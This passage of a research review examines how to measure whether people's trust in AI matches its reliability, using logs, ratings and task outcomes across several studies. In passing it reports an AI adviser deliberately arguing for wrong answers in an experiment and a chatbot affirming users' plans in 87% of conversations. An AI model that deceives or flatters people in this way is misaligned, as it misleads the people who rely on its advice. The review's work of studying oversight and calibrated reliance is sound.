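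Differences between the groups may have had causes other than AI. The developers who started using the assistant were already more active in their editors, and some "non-users" may have been asking ChatGPT for code in a browser. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore treat the differences as associations.

A code editor's log can miss a lot of careful checking. In one of the interviews, a developer who used AI regularly said of its code, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy." If his checks find no mistakes, he leaves the code as it is, and the log contains no edits. An evaluator who had only the log might count him among the most trusting users in the sample.

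### Questioning a chatbot's answers

Conversations can show doubt more directly, because users can say that they doubt an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. A language model classified the users' replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these, by disputing it or asking for evidence or confirmation. In the other 71.3%, they carried on without questioning it, which the researchers label "accepting".

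That label covers much more than trust. A user counts as accepting an answer even if they checked it elsewhere before moving on to the next question, or thought it was wrong and decided not to argue. The conversations don't show whether users clicked links or visited other websites, and only 1.3% of answers included a web address. A word-matching program flagged about 32% of answers as appealing to research, reports or experts, but it was right about two-thirds of the time, which suggests a true figure nearer 21%. Most users who wanted independent evidence would have had to leave the conversation to get it.

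The analysis also excludes answers that users did not reply to. If every conversation ended with one such answer, about one answer in six is missing. Some users who did not reply will have got what they wanted, and others will have left because they no longer believed the AI. Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were correct either, so a user who challenged an answer may have spotted an error or made one.

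The 28.7% figure also averages over very different conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. After questioning one answer, a user was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but this was mostly because some conversations involved more questioning throughout. In conversations with ten or more exchanges, the difference fell to 3.9 points when exchanges were compared only with others in the same conversation. Before treating a burst of questions as a loss of trust, evaluators should therefore check whether the user was asking just as many at the start.

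A classifier can also miss doubts. One person reviewed samples of the replies that the language model had labelled as questioning, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

### Reasons to rely other than trust

Reliance at work often has causes other than trust, and several can operate at once. Without these other causes, records of reliance would be a good measure of trust despite all these gaps.

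*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes people using AI out of both convenience and obligation. It surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, who plan software products and coordinate the people building them. Among those who didn't manage staff, 81% said AI often saved them time, and 47% said their manager had encouraged them to use it. One in four people managers mentioned pressure from leadership to get more staff using it. One respondent wrote that "we have no choice but to use GenAI at work", and another complained that colleagues were advertising trivial uses of AI to look relevant because they feared for their jobs. A log would not distinguish use driven by such pressure from any other use.

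Microsoft's logs also show why researchers shouldn't replace such records with self-reports of AI use. Self-reported use correlated with the number of logged queries at only 0.37. This probably understates how well people knew their own habits, because the survey asked about generative AI in general and the logs covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot. In addition, 62% of non-managers chose the top answer, "daily or almost daily", which doesn't distinguish someone who asks two questions a day from someone who asks fifty.

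Workload can force people to rely on output they would rather check. When Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, and approving them one at a time soon becomes impractical. People may therefore delegate steps because they have no time to read them, even if they have little trust in the agent.

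Fatigue has a similar effect over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Users probably read the plans and click through the permission requests, since they are unlikely to trust an agent's commands almost completely while distrusting two-fifths of its plans. However, a user may also reject a sound plan because she wants something else. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them.

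Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer, because it replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit is the natural explanation, since nothing suggests that the testers' opinion of the agent improved so much in one sitting. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automated alternative to manual approval.

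Default settings also affect recorded behaviour. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in "auto mode", where a separate program reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Before that date, a person who never opened the settings approved every action by hand. Afterwards, the agent acted without asking that person for approval. An analyst who extended the February curves into the autumn could find a steep rise in autonomy among people whose trust in the agent hadn't changed.

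## The argument for combining the three sources

Because each of the three sources can mislead on its own, many researchers recommend collecting several kinds of evidence about the same people. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Calibrated trust relates a person's attitude, their behaviour and what the AI can really do, so no single source contains all of it.
2. Task outcomes, trust ratings and behavioural traces each have blind spots.
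3. Their blind spots differ.
4. When sources with different errors agree, they are stronger evidence than any one of them, and when they disagree, the disagreement is informative.

Therefore, evaluators should collect all three.

It is easy to accept that each source has blind spots. The other premises all face serious objections.

### Whether evaluators need trust ratings

The claim that calibrated trust relates three things conflates two questions, whether people's attitudes match what the AI can do and whether their behaviour does. An evaluator who cares only about behaviour has good reason to leave attitudes out.

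The method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the person's own answer, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the right answer, but no trust ratings. Its scale runs from the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, to what a rational decision-maker could expect from choosing between their answers case by case. Suppose the housing reviewer would get 70 of 100 applications right alone, the AI would get 80 right, and a rational decision-maker would get 90. If she makes 84 correct decisions with the AI, she has achieved 40% of the possible gain.

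*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites recent evidence that trust measurements don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Human factors and folk models* makes a more radical objection to concepts like trust. Its main example is complacency, which researchers have used to explain why operators fail to notice that automation has gone wrong. The paper objects that this explanation replaces one label with another and that no evidence could refute it. The same objection could apply to the claim that a reviewer followed bad advice because she trusted the AI too much.

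The complaint is fair if the only evidence of her trust is that she followed the advice. It is much weaker if researchers measure trust separately, because they can then find that trust and reliance don't vary together. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

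In a position paper on explainable AI, which gives people reasons for its output, Scharowski and colleagues argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. They compare two studies of whether explanations increase trust. One defined trust as the percentage of the AI's predictions that people followed, and found an increase. The other used a survey scale and found no effect. These results need not conflict, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured trust. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who collect only ratings may wrongly assume that people will rely on a system, and that those who record only behaviour may wrongly assume that people trust it. They suggest measuring both. Their argument shows that neither measure can replace the other, but an evaluator who never draws conclusions about trust can accept it and still leave out the ratings.

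A better reason to collect ratings is that evaluators usually care about more than the decisions they recorded. Reviewers may have to use the AI during a trial, but those who distrust it may stop using it if the office later makes it optional. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, considers reliance the better measure of calibrated trust but still wants researchers to ask people whether they trust a system, because their perceptions affect whether they adopt it. He points out that nobody would want an explanation technique that made people rely on a machine they felt they didn't trust.

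Attitudes may also help predict future use. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) asked participants to rate an adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. It separately measured their intention to use the adviser again, because the practical consequence of trust is often continued reliance. Intentions are only forecasts, so an evaluator who can wait a month and count who came back will have better evidence.

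Ratings can also help predict behaviour that nobody has recorded. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance in situations that nobody anticipated. A trial of 100 applications can't show what reviewers will do when the subsidy rules change and the AI starts making a new kind of mistake. Reviewers who expect the AI to be right 99% of the time will probably take longer to notice the new mistakes than those who expect 80%. Ratings are useful here only to the extent that they predict behaviour.

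Finally, attitudes can help explain poor reliance. Guo and Wu's framework distinguishes people who are wrong about how often the AI is right from people who know its accuracy but don't use the information they are shown. Telling people the AI's accuracy might help the first group, while the second may need better incentives or a better display. Two reviewers can accept the same 13 mistakes, one because she thinks the AI is nearly perfect and the other because she doesn't open the files. Asking them how accurate they think the AI is would help tell them apart.

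All this supports asking about expected accuracy and future use more than it supports using a general trust score.

Another gap in the argument is that evaluators can collect all three sources and still not know what the AI can do. A software team might record how long tasks take, how much programmers trust their assistant and how many suggestions they accept, without checking whether the suggestions were right. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers and recommends judging behaviour relative to the system's performance. Only 4 of the papers had broken behaviour down this way. Miller recommends deliberately varying the AI's quality. In one design he describes, participants gain experience with two agents, one better than the other, and then choose which should handle each new task without seeing the agents' answers.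 People who choose the worse agent as often as the better one are not calibrated, regardless of how they rate their trust.

### How errors become shared

Agreement between measures is strong evidence only if they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Suppose reviewers in one office in five trust their AI too much, and each of three measures flags 80% of those offices and 20% of the others. If one measure flags an office, the chance that it has the problem is 50%. How much flags from the other two measures raise that chance depends on how far the three measures' errors share causes.

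| Relation between the three measures | Chance that all three give a false alarm in a sound office | Chance of a real problem after three alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 94% |
| Half of each measure's alarms have a shared cause | 10% | 59% |
| Fully dependent | 20% | 50% |

The 0.8% is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which assumes that the three measures are independent. Fully dependent measures always give the same result, so three of them provide no more information than one. Most of the benefit of combining them disappears even when only half of the alarms have a shared cause.

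Task outcomes and ratings can share errors because feedback on results shapes trust. If the housing reviewer gets a batch of mostly routine applications, the AI will be right on nearly all of them and she will score well. When her manager tells her so, she may rate the AI more highly. Her score and rating would then both seem to be evidence that she works well with the AI, but both depend on the same easy batch.

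Behaviour and ratings can share errors if people adjust their ratings to justify what they have just done. A reviewer who has followed 90 recommendations may find it uncomfortable to say that she distrusts the AI, even if she followed many of them because she was short of time. Time pressure would then make both the log and the questionnaire suggest high trust. Evaluators can check for this by asking a randomly chosen half of the reviewers about their trust before a batch and the other half after it.

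A mistake in the ground truth affects more measures. If the specialist panel misunderstands the rule on foreign income, its figure for the AI's accuracy will be wrong, and so will the reviewer's score, her over-reliance rate and the calibration error of her trust.

An evaluator may also have fewer sources than it seems. Benk and Sokol (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026) observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. A study that reports this count under both names has only one measurement.

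Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration makes sense only when a problem is well defined and somebody can establish the right answer. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is right about the distance. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. An evaluator would find that the recommendation was correct and that the hiker trusted and followed it. The hiker's mistake was to ask which path was shorter instead of whether to wait or turn back, and more evidence about trust in the answer would not reveal that. An evaluator who recorded the injury would at least have reason to look for the mistake, but would probably count a hiker who made the same choice and got home safely as a success. The objection is weaker for the housing office,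 where the rules largely settle who qualifies, than for someone asking a chatbot whether to change careers.

### What triangulation can establish

Social scientists use the term triangulation for studying one question with several methods whose errors they expect to differ. The sociologist Norman Denzin, who did much to popularise the idea, argued for combining methods in 1978 on the grounds that "the flaws of one method are often the strengths of another". Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, distinguishes combining methods from combining investigators, theories, or data from different times, places or people. Collecting task outcomes, survey ratings and behavioural traces is an example of combining methods.

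Sandra Mathison, in *Why Triangulate?* (1988), doubts that the biases of different methods will cancel out, because nobody had properly explained why they should. She describes an evaluation of a school mathematics project in which teachers reported teaching mathematics for an average of 48 minutes a day, and evaluators observed lessons averaging 45 minutes. The evaluators had been sceptical of both figures, since teachers might report what their district recommended and might extend a lesson when observed. Mathison takes the agreement as a sign that they had been too sceptical, especially as the district recommended only 30 minutes. But teachers who wanted to seem keen might have exaggerated in the survey and also taught for longer while observed, so the two methods could agree on a number that was too high.

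In Mathison's other examples, the methods disagreed. Teachers said they extensively used cards with short mathematics activities for spare moments in the day, but evaluators saw only 14 such activities in more than 200 classroom observations. Mathison suggests that teachers sincerely liked the idea but found it hard to put into practice. If the evaluators came mainly for mathematics lessons, they may also have missed the spare moments when teachers used the cards. Mathison argues that such conflicts are as useful as agreement, but that researchers have to explain them using what else they know about the setting.

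Measures of different things need not agree, and they can corroborate each other only if they measure the same thing. When the insurance clerk reports low trust in a model that she uses for every claim, her rating and the log may both be accurate. Denzin warns researchers not to expect different methods to produce one coherent picture, and lists finding a common subject for them as a basic problem. He also says that research can never capture objective reality. That is hard to accept about the housing AI, because whether an applicant's income is below the limit is a matter of fact.

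Agreement among the three sources is useful when they all bear on the same specific claim. Suppose an evaluator suspects that reviewers rarely check unusual applications. If the suspicion is right, reviewers should report little checking when surveyed, open few of the documents, and miss many obvious mistakes. The claim that reviewers trust the AI is too vague to test this way.

### Separating the trait from the method

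Two measures may agree because they measure the same thing or because they use similar methods. To find out which, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of several characteristics, which they called traits, by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

In an invented example, 200 housing reviewers say in a survey how often they follow the AI on routine applications and on unusual ones. The office's software also records how often they follow it on each kind. The numbers in brackets show measurement reliability, which is how well each measure correlates with a repetition of itself.

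| | Survey, routine | Survey, unusual | Log, routine | Log, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, routine | (0.85) | | | |
| Survey, unusual | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Log, routine | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Log, unusual | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske's first test is that correlations between different measures of the same trait should be well above zero. Here they are weak, at 0.25 for routine applications and 0.22 for unusual ones. Second, they should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which they barely do (those are 0.20 and 0.15). Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they are far lower than those, which are 0.70 in the survey and 0.55 in the log. A fourth test, whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, needs at least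 three traits. A reviewer's survey answers depend more on how she answers surveys than on which applications the question is about. An evaluator who had only the survey would conclude too confidently from the 0.70 that people who follow the AI on routine applications also follow it on unusual ones.

In real data, measures of different traits often correlate strongly when they share a method. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Judgements of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. For the same trait, the judgements and the test correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, partly because the test's reliability was only 0.28 to 0.42. In another study, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64 when researchers measured both by interview,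 but at 0.19 and 0.08 when they measured one by interview and the other by a checklist. The interviews alone might have seemed to reveal a general attitude to authority.

The same doubt applies to the near-identical slider ratings that Ventura and colleagues collected. The similarity could come from a single attitude or from an effect of the sliders, and these explanations can't be separated with only one method.

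Collecting all three sources isn't enough if each one measures a different thing. If evaluators measure trust only by ratings, reliance only by logs and performance only by scoring decisions, every comparison between traits is also a comparison between methods. A weak correlation between ratings and logs could then mean that trust has little to do with reliance, or that surveys and logs seldom agree about anything. Even product managers' reports of how often they used AI matched Microsoft's logs only loosely, so the second explanation is plausible. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by measuring at least one thing in two ways, for example by also asking reviewers how often they follow the AI.

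Psychologists still use the matrix. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes an extended version, because statistical models based on the original often fail to reach a solution and researchers disagree about how to specify them.

### An experiment with three measures

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the argument for combining measures. The study examined how people respond to chain-of-thought explanations, in which an AI sets out its reasoning step by step. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the AI's reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The verdict matched the label in a published benchmark for half of the items. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The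 researchers also varied its tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

Participants then said, in a fixed order, whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Tone of the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
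| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

If Park and colleagues had asked only about trust or agreement, they would have concluded that a confident tone makes no difference. Answers to their question about errors suggest that it makes people less critical. But those answers alone would not have shown that people who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as those who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while people who reported an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust at only 1.99.

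The results don't clearly show that tone reduced people's ability to find errors, because a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined. Participants reported errors in 58% of the flawed explanations on average and in 15.5% of the sound ones, or about 48% overall. The figures for the three tones average 46%, close to the overall rate, so they seem to include sound explanations. Unwillingness to report errors can't fully explain the effect of tone, though, because that effect was largest for explanations with a missing step.

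Answers to the question about errors also reflected people's opinions of the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of participants reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark, and 27% did if it was wrong. When the reasoning was flawed, the share rose from about 46% to 69%. A wrong verdict increased reports of errors by about 23 percentage points whether or not the reasoning contained one. Many participants who reported an error seem to have meant that they disagreed with the conclusion. Since agreement also correlated with trust at 0.82, participants' opinions of the verdict probably influenced their answers about errors, agreement and trust.

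Park and colleagues call error reports and agreement behavioural measures, but participants gave both, along with their trust ratings, by answering questions in the same sitting. Asking first whether the reasoning contained an error may have prompted people to look for one, and those who had just reported one may have lowered their trust ratings to be consistent. Nobody had to make a decision with the AI's help, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure reliance in tasks with consequences. The experiment shows that asking several questions can reveal what asking one would miss, but it doesn't test whether adding logs and task outcomes would reveal more.

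### The cost, and when two sources are enough

The three sources take very different amounts of time to collect. If three specialists each spend 20 minutes on every one of the 100 housing applications, establishing the ground truth takes 100 hours. Asking the reviewer what share of the AI's answers she expects to be right takes less than a minute, so leaving that question out saves almost no time. The office's software may already record her decisions. Time limits matter more to a housing office, which has applications to process, than to the researchers Denzin describes. He considers limits of time and money the least of the problems with triangulation because committed researchers will persist despite them.

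An office that can fund more evidence may do better to check more applications than to add another kind of measure. With 100 applications, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the AI's accuracy but about 21 points for the reviewer's over-reliance rate. The second margin is wider because the over-reliance rate is based only on the 20 applications the AI got wrong, and a questionnaire can't make up for having so few errors to study.

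Using more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three independent measures each give a false alarm 20% of the time, at least one will do so in 49% of offices where nothing is wrong. An evaluator who acts on whichever measure looks worst will therefore raise far more false alarms than one who relies on a single measure. Deciding in advance what each result would mean reduces this risk.

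Two sources are enough for some purposes. If people have to use an AI and see its advice on every case, and the right answers are known, behavioural traces and scored decisions can show whether they rely on it appropriately. If the evaluator also has people's own answers, Guo and Wu's framework can show how much they lost and whether they followed the AI too often or on the wrong cases. Before an office introduces an AI, there are no traces, but an evaluator can compare the accuracy reviewers expect with the accuracy the AI achieved in tests. This comparison shows whether their expectations are calibrated, but not how they will use the AI.

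Ratings are worth adding when people can choose whether to use the AI, when the evaluator wants to know why people rely on it badly, or when people will soon face situations that the trial didn't include. Without ground truth, ratings and logs can show how much people like and use an AI, but not whether their liking or use is justified, even if the ratings and logs agree perfectly.

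## How closely ratings, behaviour and performance agree

Trust ratings are usually less closely related to how much people use a system than researchers long assumed, so evaluators need to measure both. The best-known evidence for a close link came from the simulated pasteurisation plant, where Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted the automation, and they monitored it less the more they trusted it. Most later studies have found a much weaker link between trust and use.

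### A low average correlation

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and "dependence", their word for reliance. They found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average, so people who trust automation more than others do not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton (2023) reported an earlier version of the review in a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. It found 14 articles on the general relationship between trust and reliance, with an average correlation of 0.15. Trust ratings therefore account for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average trust will also show above-average reliance, compared with 50% by chance.

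The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Muir and Moray's experiments supplied two of them, 0.71 and −0.16, each from only six operators. The 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from −0.24 to 0.97, so it is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. Muir and Moray may have based their conclusion on how trust and use changed together over time, rather than on whether the more trusting operators used the automation more. Correlations can even change sign between a whole sample and the groups within it. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, from 2021, and classes it as failed.

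Trust may be a better predictor of how closely people watch automation than of whether they use it. In the studies that tracked eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. But this average comes from only three correlations in two papers, and one of them is based on six operators.

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's accuracy. Better automation raised both trust ratings and reliance, but raised ratings twice as much. This is consistent with the low correlation across people, because a more accurate aid can raise nearly everyone's trust and use even if the people who trust it most are not the ones who use it most.

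People aren't necessarily making a mistake when their behaviour changes more slowly than their ratings. Those who can't spot an aid's errors may do best by following it every time. If they already do, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, they have good reason to trust it more but can't follow it more often. The two-to-one ratio also depends on how researchers convert ratings and rates of use to a common scale.

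Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flying tasks at once and let them hand parts of the work to automation that was right 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators completed one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology and another, the Jian scale, about the automation they had just used. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation. An aviator's performance score rose by about one point for each 10% increase in the time the automation was on. The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher.

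The study was too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use. In a group of 17, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so researchers would usually miss one of 0.15 or even 0.35.

### A questionnaire about one piece of health advice

The average may be low because most trust questionnaires are too general. A person's overall opinion of automation may be a poor predictor of whether she will follow a particular recommendation. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about a single piece of health advice.

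The questionnaire began as 60 items written by a language model. An automated procedure cut these to 28 by removing items that were too similar or did not group consistently with the others. Ratings by ten experts then reduced the 28 to five items on trust and five on distrust, and thirty lay people judged whether the wording was clear. One of the trust items is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice."

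To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues recruited 385 people in the UK. Each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then saw advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The researchers measured reliance only in the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, by recording whether they followed the advice when they chose again.

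| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA, distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The more closely a questionnaire matched the decision, the better it predicted that decision. The closest match was clearly a better predictor than the general propensity scale. Its advantage over the Jian scale is less certain, because a standard test for comparing correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.09.

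Even the strongest of these correlations leaves about 88% of the variation in switching unexplained, and two features of the study may have inflated that correlation. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so those who had just switched may have given higher ratings to be consistent. Some of the trust items also partly measure whether the person intends to follow the advice. The trust items correlated much more strongly with the Jian scale (0.67) than with what people did, perhaps partly because both are questionnaires.

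Kopka and colleagues counted a switch as reliance whether or not the AI's advice was right. Their figures therefore show how well trust predicts whether people follow advice, but not how well it predicts whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### An adviser whose accuracy the researchers controlled

Researchers can study calibration more directly by setting the adviser's accuracy in advance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

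In the first two experiments, the researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (since withdrawn), which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and it was right for about half of the participants. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. At the end, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation and how often it had said something incorrect.

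| Feedback | Adviser's accuracy in first four conversations | Adopted its answer in the fifth | Would follow it in a real situation (1–7) | How often it was incorrect (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Yes | 50% | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Yes | 0% | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| No | 100% | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| No | 50% | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No | 0% | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

With feedback, ratings and behaviour both changed in the right direction. The participants in the third row had seen the adviser get all four answers wrong. They rated their willingness to follow it at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just given up their own answer for the adviser's.

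Participants switched partly because they were least sure about the fifth question. Their average confidence in their answer was about 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser's arguments still had a sizeable effect. Participants who expected the adviser to be wrong a fifth time had good reason to keep their own answers, however unsure they were.

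The timing of the ratings may also exaggerate the conflict. Participants gave them after learning the answer to the fifth question, when some had just discovered that the adviser had talked them out of a right answer. They might have given higher ratings a minute earlier. Both figures are also group averages, so the people who switched may have been the more trusting ones. For example, if the 39% who kept their answers gave an average rating of 1.5, the other 61% must have averaged about 3.1.

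Without feedback, people's behaviour in the fifth conversation didn't track the advisers' accuracy. They followed an adviser that had always been wrong as often as one that had always been right. Their ratings tracked accuracy somewhat better. They said the always-right adviser had been incorrect less often than the other two, but they couldn't tell the one that was wrong half the time from the one that was always wrong. The differences in their willingness to follow the advisers were not statistically significant.

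This comparison makes behaviour look slightly less sensitive to accuracy than it was, because the ratings covered all five conversations and the 89% comes from only the last. In the first four, participants discussed questions on which they had been very confident. When the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right adviser won them over 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. So their behaviour did depend on accuracy when they knew enough to resist a bad argument, but they didn't carry the lesson over to a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were vaguely aware of the adviser's errors but not enough to change what they did, or that they based their ratings on how often they had gone along with the adviser.

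### Confident people and human advisers

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, which addressed the concern that the first two experiments had recruited different kinds of people. The last question was also much harder for the adviser, because the adviser now always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some participants had a conversation with the adviser, and others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

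| | Right in first four, feedback | Wrong in first four, feedback | Right in first four, no feedback | Wrong in first four, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the wrong answer after a conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Adopted the wrong answer after a hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Feedback again made people's reliance depend on the adviser's record. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The better performance of ratings in the second experiment only partly reappeared. Among participants who had conversations without feedback, the adviser's record affected ratings of how persuasive and deceptive the adviser was, but had no significant effect on ratings of how often the adviser was incorrect.

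Good evidence about a system's record can lead to a bad decision. These participants had learned from four examples that the adviser was accurate, and 67% of them then gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of when the adviser gave a different one. They had the best reason to trust the adviser but the lowest accuracy on the last question. An evaluator who scored only that question would conclude that they trusted the adviser far too much, although its record had given them no reason to doubt it.

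In the fourth experiment, which recruited members of the public online, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. On the last question, 90% of people adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet participants recognised that the always-right humans had made fewer errors. They noticed the humans' accuracy without relying on them more for it, perhaps because many gave poor explanations even for right answers. (One told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".)

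This is the other case in which ratings tracked accuracy better than behaviour did, though the result depends on which rating is used. Participants' estimates of errors reflected the accuracy of both kinds of adviser. Their stated willingness to follow the adviser rose with accuracy only for the AI, as did their actual reliance. An evaluator who wants to know whether people have noticed a system's errors should therefore ask about the errors, while asking whether they would follow its advice gives a better idea of what they will do.

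### More trust, but the same donations

People can also trust one adviser much more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with a chatbot, another person or no one.

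| Adviser | Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | How convincing the advice was | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.64 | 5.01 | £25.8 |
| Human | 4.35 | 3.45 | £28.3 |
| None | – | – | £30.4 |

The gap in perceived trustworthiness was large, at 0.92 standard deviations, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. The results are compatible with people giving about £8 less after talking to an AI than after talking to a human, or about £3 more, so the type of adviser may still have made a difference.

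Maier and colleagues found a likely reason in the transcripts. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. If two advisers recommend the same amount, average donations will be similar even if people follow one adviser far more closely. To find out whether people did so, researchers would have to measure how far each person moved towards her own adviser's suggestion, using a measure such as the weight of advice.

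The AI also affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who hears that her plan is sensible may well think highly of the adviser but has no reason to change the plan, so a high rating is consistent with an unchanged donation. Because nobody can say what the right donation is, the experiment can show whether trust and behaviour are correlated but not whether either was calibrated.

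### How much could be measurement error

Self-reports and behaviour are also weakly related in areas other than trust. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Patton's average of 0.15 falls within that range.

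Their first explanation is that many behavioural measures have low measurement reliability. They define it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

measurement reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A single decision is a poor measure of a person's general tendency to rely on AI. Whether a housing reviewer follows one recommendation depends on the application, how tired she is and whether she happened to open the payslips. A questionnaire averages several similar answers, which cancels out much of this kind of noise.

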